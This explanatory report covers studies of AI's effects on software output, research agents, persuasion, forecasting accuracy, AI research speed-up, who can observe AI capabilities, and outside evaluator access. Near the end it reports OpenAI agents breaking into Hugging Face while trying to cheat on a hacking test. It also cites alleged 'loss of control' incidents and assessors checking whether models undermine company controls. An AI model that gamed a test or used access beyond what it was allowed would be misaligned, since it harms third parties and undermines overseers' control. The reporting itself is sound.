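Software developers leave a record of almost every change they make, so researchers can measure how much of a gain in one stage of their work carries through to the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

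| Measure | Output compared with similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, because people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the standard formula for combining them becomes:

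output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent.

The gains shrank further once software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

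*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses 802 developers' records from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests each per month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2.

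AI probably caused only part of that increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither of which was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience with the tools. The company placed no limit on AI use, so they consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

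The company had its own bottleneck in human review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the researchers did not measure what the extra code was worth, so a doubling of pull requests is compatible with the much smaller increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

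### Engineering and research judgement

The bottleneck can also be an ability that the model itself lacks. AI agents do well on many research tasks that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also handle a whole research project. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

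The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The study's collaborators had been too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

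The agents mostly failed at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments that could not settle the question, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design of the research, the agents added caveats to their claims and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a further run on one of the questions.

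Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research rather than on improving results that a program can measure. If most of it comes from improving measurable results, the agents' engineering skill could speed up AI development considerably even though they cannot yet write a good paper.

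### A large effect on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Researchers from AISI and British and American universities, including Oxford, arranged 18,978 text conversations in which 6,923 people talked to either an AI model or a human persuader, usually about a British political issue. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

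The advantage also held in an experiment with real money, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage might therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, where it cannot deliver so much information at once.

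Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

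A political campaign would also have trouble getting people to take part in these conversations. The participants were paid, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign persuaded 2 percent of voters to have one, an average shift of 12.9 points among them would move opinion across the electorate by only about a quarter of a point. Online platforms might block the campaign's accounts, and its opponents could use the same AI.

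### Which scores have carried over

Test scores have best predicted effects in use when the test included most of the real task. AI's advantage in text conversations extended to immediate donations, and strong coding scores have led to more code and to competent engineering on new research projects. But scores on biology questions poorly predicted novices' success in the laboratory. Gains in writing code mostly did not lead to finished software that people used, and skill at engineering did not produce good research.

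It is still unclear how well hacking scores predict success against defended networks, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps, a model that made no mistakes would complete only 19 percent of its attacks. Defenders can use AI too, so their chance of stopping an attacker may rise as the models improve.

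This pattern comes from a few studies in different fields, none of which shows how much a higher score increases the effect. To learn that, researchers would have to give similar people models with different scores. A study by He and colleagues could not reliably separate the effects of three successive model releases, because developers were using AI more each month anyway. When the researchers entered a false release date as a check, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

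For the most dangerous uses, people have to estimate the last step by judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely given that result.

### Why field studies lag behind the models

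Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks. METR's time horizon for software tasks was doubling about every 131 days, a rate that would multiply it by about 2.6 between the trial's end and its publication. Ability in biology may not have grown at the same rate, but the models had clearly changed by the time the results were published.

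A null result from an older model therefore does not set a limit for newer ones. Even the upper end of Hong and colleagues' range, 2.62, applies only to the models, users and tasks they studied. A modest improvement could have a large effect if it removed the obstacle that stopped most people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, a task similar to the work on which Hong's participants received many wrong answers. Users may also become better at questioning the models.

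Wider use of AI can make it harder to compare work fairly with and without it. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most, so METR considers its estimates of the time saved unreliable and probably too low.

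Developers can run smaller trials before release, but these may prove very little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or a rival model to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, but did no laboratory work. The report acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A small trial with no significant result cannot support that conclusion. Reflection's laboratory trials, for more capable models, were still at an early stage in November 2026.

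*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that researchers describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing only whether uplift occurred. Such a description can remain useful after the models change. If researchers know that novices failed because they ordered the wrong materials, they don't have to repeat the eight-week trial to check whether a new model corrects that mistake.

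## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Researchers can usually check a forecast of an AI model's score on a public test within a year or two, whereas they had to wait more than twenty years to check the military forecasts for 2020. Since 2021, several groups have collected dated forecasts of AI progress, often with probabilities, which avoids some of the problems Muehlhauser found in older studies. Most of these forecasts were too low, but some well-known ones were too high.

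### The 2021 contest on mathematics problems

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to forecast AI progress on four tests. The group recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems that the group had published. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them.

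Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected the best MATH score on June 30, 2022 to be 12.7 percent, but it was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they had expected 57.1 percent, and the result was about 68 percent. They had considered both results very unlikely. They also somewhat underestimated progress on a video test, but overestimated how quickly models would learn to resist images designed to fool them.

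Google published the 50.3 percent result on MATH on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited until the next day, the same forecast would have been slightly too high. Measuring the error in years is therefore more informative. The forecasters had expected the best model to pass 50 percent in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly optimistic, and it did so about three years earlier.

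Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty the forecasters could express, but this does not explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3 percent even in 2026.

Forecasters did better the next year. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranks himself level with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and ahead of both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions). The ranking is weak evidence because he was judging his own forecasts and had only two questions to compare. The result also depended on the rules, which did not allow calculators.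 A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3 percent soon afterwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, which covered AI and other subjects such as climate change and nuclear war. On the questions about AI test results, both groups predicted too little progress.

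### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
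| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the test forecasts were close. The large miss on Cybench came partly from many respondents assuming that developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting value. The true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents were not sceptical about AI, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

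The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent at the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

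A reader of that report pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems from a set of only 15. That gives a 95 percent range of about 12 to 62 percent for the model's true success rate, so it could have been close to the experts' 14 percent. The forecast was still wrong by the institute's scoring rule, which uses the highest score a model reaches. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.

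In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the institute asked what the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's tasks would be by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

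The experts forecast that the 80 percent horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80 percent horizon had doubled at that rate, it would have reached about 5.8 hours. The experts therefore forecast much slower progress than a simple extrapolation would have predicted.

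Todd, a writer on AI who took part in the panel, made a similar mistake in 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32 percent at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. His later forecast of 6 hours for the 80 percent horizon was more accurate.

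Qualitative forecasts are harder to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions its author made in January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a series of AI proofs, the author decided this prediction had failed, but found the case more ambiguous on closer examination.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

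*2025 in AI predictions* lists several forecasters who expected too much, including Elon Musk, who wrote in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Another gave a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics.

No AI solved a mathematical problem of this kind in 2025, but OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to check the proof. If it holds, the forecast for 2025 was less than a year too early. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving one, which would be about 28 years too late.

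The best-known fast forecast is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated a pace for each measure, with 100 percent meaning that progress matched the scenario. The overall pace was about 65 percent, but the measures differed widely:

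- **Software repairs.** The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizon.** The 80 percent horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in the project's forecasting model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on a graph it had published with an error.

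The overall figure also depends on how the project combined the measures. The project got 65 percent by averaging across categories of predictions. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions is 75 percent, but seven of those were about computing power.

If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become about 32. The rapid takeoff would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

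In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, or about 75 percent. Part of the rise may come from a change in what the project counted, because it had dropped the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025, when progress was slow. The update also reported that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects, AI companies were less secure than predicted, and a survey showed no increase in public concern about AI. The pace estimate measures how late predicted events are, so it leaves out any that never happen.

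The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026. Dates on Metaculus have moved later too. In July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. These dates are not directly comparable because the definitions differ.

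A forecast date can move later even if progress is no slower than expected. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening each year until it does. The median date stays about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later for every year that passes without the event.

### Jump or trend

A forecaster can check whether AI has made a capability jump by converting a gain into years of progress at the earlier rate, as AI Impacts did for ships and explosives. Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests into one number, suits this method because it has risen steadily. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the index was rising by 15 points a year.

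GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162 on the index in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. At the trend rate of 15 points a year, a five-point gain takes four months, and just over four months had passed. GPT-6 Astra was therefore on trend by this measure, although it was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical for hacking. The calculation is rough because both scores have some error, and an error of one point changes the result by about 24 days.

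Scores on single tests rose much more abruptly. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles was 0.5 percent in March 2026, 30 percent in July and 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The September figure comes from the standard harness.

A test's range of difficulty can produce such a rise even if ability improves steadily. Suppose a model's chance of solving a task is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

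Each new model gains two units of ability. One test has only tasks of difficulty 10, and the other has tasks spread evenly from 0 to 20:

| Ability | Score if every task has difficulty 10 | Score if difficulty runs from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 6 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 12% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 88% | 60% |
| 14 | 98% | 70% |

When a test's tasks are all about equally difficult, models that are improving steadily seem to make almost no progress, then improve suddenly and stop. Averaging scores across tasks of different difficulty shows the steady improvement and so removes some false jumps.

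The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this explanation fairly well. Solving the formula for ability minus difficulty gives ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which is −5.3 for the March score, −0.8 for July and 0.5 for September. The gain was about one unit a month in both periods. Three results are too few to establish a trend, and the calculation treats the score as a simple success rate. Scores before March were too close to zero to show whether progress was equally fast then.

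Averaging can also hide a real jump. Suppose an index is the average of 20 skills, each of which normally gains 5 points in four months. If hacking gains 40 points and the other 19 skills gain 5 each, the index rises by 6.75 points instead of the usual 5. The extra 1.75 points equal about six weeks of progress at the normal rate of 15 points a year, which could easily pass for noise. Epoch uses a more complicated statistical model than this, but a sudden gain in one skill would have a similarly small effect on its index.

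AI models' hacking ability rose faster than expected in 2026. AISI reported in May that two models had exceeded the trends it had fitted to earlier models' results on hacking tasks, though the tasks were too easy to show by how much. A security planner who watched only a general index of AI capability could have missed this change, so a separate forecast for hacking would have been more useful.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

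METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of a faster trend. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its main measure, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in the company's research.

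According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

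The data could reflect either a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If forecasters count only public models, thezvi notes, they can argue that AI jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept improving at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting increase more likely. If the increase is lasting, forecasters would have to raise the expected rate of progress as well as the starting point, as with record airspeed after 1956.

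If METR is right, some recent forecasts were again too low. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI 2027 scenario projected that AI would speed up software research 1.9 times by the end of that year, and in August the AI Futures Project still considered this one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. After METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would apparently happen in 2027 "after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility.

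In November, OpenAI published its own study, with more data than METR could release, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, Mother Jones reports. Naam uses OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied.

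Naam's comparison covers untidy daily work, while METR's index covers well-specified tests, so progress on the tests could have sped up without a matching change in the work. The two companies may also differ. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

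## Who can see an AI capability before it is used

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models only because the company showed it scores from models the public had never seen. The people who build a model may have good measurements of a capability that no one else knows about, including governments and rival companies that may have to respond to it.

### From the developer outwards

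The developer can test a model at every stage of training, try different harnesses and watch its own staff use it. It may still miss an ability that its tests do not cover. Everyone else relies on less direct evidence:

| Observer | Main evidence | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Models, records and staff that the developer lets them see | Anything outside the agreed scope |
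| The developer's government | Early tests, company reports, plans for data centres | Results that no law or agreement covers |
| Rival firms | Published scores, released models, researchers who change jobs | Unreleased models |
| Rival states | Chip purchases, data centres, energy use, stolen files | New algorithms, and what the computers are for |

A restricted release only slightly increases the number of people who can see what a model can do. When OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of customers, most rivals could read its scores but not test it.

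A foreign intelligence service may see more of an AI capability before it is used than the public in the developer's own country does. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites RAND experts who thought leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against skilled state hackers.

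### Use inside the company

A company's engineers may use a new model before its release to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. First use then happens inside the company, before public measurement. The effects can be large, if METR is right that such use caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and using it doubles the pace of the company's research. The company releases the model in May. In those four months, it has made as much progress as it would have made in eight months at the old pace. An outsider who assumes the new release is the company's best work is therefore eight months behind, measured at the old pace.

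Releasing models sooner narrows this gap but leaves less time to test them. Brundage reports that companies sometimes held models back for many months around 2023, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted a few days to a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to competition.

Outsiders may notice what a company's agents are doing before the company does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its own report on the incident. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as quoted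 in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, but it suggests that outsiders may not have known about many of the incidents.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Poor visibility matters most if a state intends to act on what it sees. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. They are concerned about superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it could dominate the others if it had sole control, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would try to stop the project first.

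Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To prevent misunderstandings, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate:

1. Spy on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly steal a model or spoil its training, for example by making chips fail more often.
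3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with malicious code.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Threaten things unrelated to AI, or widen the conflict.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before its rival finishes developing the AI. It must therefore know roughly how close the rival is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely on spying at first and then to demand inspections. In time, an AI system might inspect a data centre and report only whether the owner was following the rules, which would protect the owner's secrets.

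They consider computation the most reliable outward sign of capability. Their chart shows a 96.5 percent correlation between the computation used to train a model and its combined test performance, over a thousandfold range of computation. That correlation is strong, but it still leaves room for error. If the models are spread evenly over that range, about 95 percent of them perform like a typical model trained with between a third and three times as much computation. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a threefold difference equals nine or ten months of growth. Two critics of the proposal, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think the United States and China are probably only months apart, so the error could be as large as the lead.

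An outside analyst also has to estimate a model's training computation, which does not reflect gains from post-training or from extra computation when the model answers.

### Whether states can see enough

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that states can reliably detect the relevant thresholds. A state that counts chips and data centres may miss a better algorithm. Progress may also come in a burst that ends before an intelligence agency understands it, or be spread across many laboratories and sites. Arnold adds that spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to copy it, so the surveillance could start a conflict.

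Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that matched expensive American ones at a much lower reported cost. He cites a report that it surprised many leading American developers as well as policymakers. Langan Riekhof and Lin, by contrast, write that most AI researchers were not surprised. Either way, the example shows that a government can miss an advance that some specialists see coming, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have seen it.

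A false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed advance. Arnold imagines the United States preparing to attack China after seeing it stockpile chips, when China only wants to offer cloud computing across the country. Suppose 10 of 200 large projects are real bids for dominance, and that nine of those 10 begin with a surge in chip purchases, as do 38 of the 190 ordinary projects. A state that attacked after every surge would hit about four ordinary projects for each real bid.

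Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and he answered his critics there. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), he and a colleague make three replies that bear on observation:

- Poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Agreed steps of escalation and inspections would reduce that danger.
- States would probably have time to respond. Most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, not days.
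- A red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The first reply is right that the problem would exist anyway, but a policy of sabotage makes each mistake more serious. The comparison with the power grid is less convincing. A vague threshold can deter people if they can tell when someone is getting close to it, and everyone would notice a blackout. But the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, fully automated AI research, is a kind of internal use. It could take place on the same computers as ordinary work, and outsiders might see no change.

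Other critics make a related point about the threshold. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear attack is an unmistakable signal to respond. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. But pre-emption needs better information than retaliation, because the state has to recognise a threat before it has done any harm.

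### The period of ambiguity

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than a powerful AI system itself. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, she considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. Before AGI arrives, she argues, states will not know how capable their rivals are or what would provoke them. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

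Kreps therefore argues that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than a slow approach, as long as states can follow one another's progress. She assumes they could see test results, disclosures about models and the scale of training, though not the models' full designs. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

The benefit of a shorter period depends on the yearly risk of war. If that risk is 2 percent, the total risk over twenty ambiguous years is about 33 percent. Cutting the period to five years reduces the total to about 10 percent. But if the race to finish sooner raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total over five years is about 34 percent, and the states are no safer than before. Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects competition to have this kind of effect, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety.

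Transparency can also increase the risk. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states that can move faster by accepting a greater chance of disaster. The states take more risks if they learn that they are close, and fewer if they learn that they are far apart, because the leader is then comfortable and the follower has little hope of catching up. Transparency would be least reassuring in a close race, and Wildeford and Delaney describe the race between the United States and China as close.

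### When to reveal a capability

Rivals can also learn about a capability because its owner chooses to show it. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used a mathematical model of a crisis to work out when this makes sense. In their model, two states bargain while each is unsure of the other's strength. Revealing a weapon can persuade a rival that it would lose a war. But if a state reveals the weapon too early, the rival can copy it or develop a defence, and if it waits too long, it loses the chance to influence the rival. The researchers find three situations in which revealing a secret weapon is rational:

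- **In place of force.** The state is much stronger than its rival realises, so it can show the weapon instead of threatening the rival more directly.
- **To reduce risk.** The two sides are about equally strong, and the rival is gambling that it can push the crisis further. The weapon gives it a reason to reconsider.
- **To compensate.** The state has done badly in another war, and rivals now think less of its forces.

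Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States would, because Russian forces had performed poorly in Ukraine. Russia's first Oreshnik strike fits that expectation, although it came a month before they published the report. They illustrate their model mainly with hypothetical crises, so it describes what would be rational under their assumptions and does not show how often states behave that way.

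*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) found that states are more likely to reveal a capability that an enemy would struggle to counter. By that logic, a government would probably hide an AI system's ability to exploit particular software flaws, because the software's owners could fix them once they knew. It would lose less by advertising a model's general skill at research. Companies have a further reason to publish high scores, because they want to attract customers and investors.

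The threat of sabotage might change these incentives. Arnold thinks a state would try to understate its progress to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think the same threat would push states towards inspections. They also think a state that refused inspections and fortified its data centres would reveal its intentions. A secret project with no visible fortifications would be harder to detect, so the dispute again depends on what rivals can observe.

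### Wider access in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits or evaluations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly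 object to those redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, needs approval to publish.

A right to object to redactions does not let readers see the redacted evidence, as METR's October study of Anthropic showed. The choice of evaluator can also raise doubts. Anthropic is funding an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

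OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models try to undermine the company's controls, including during internal use |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Review the company's own tests of model behaviour |
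| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

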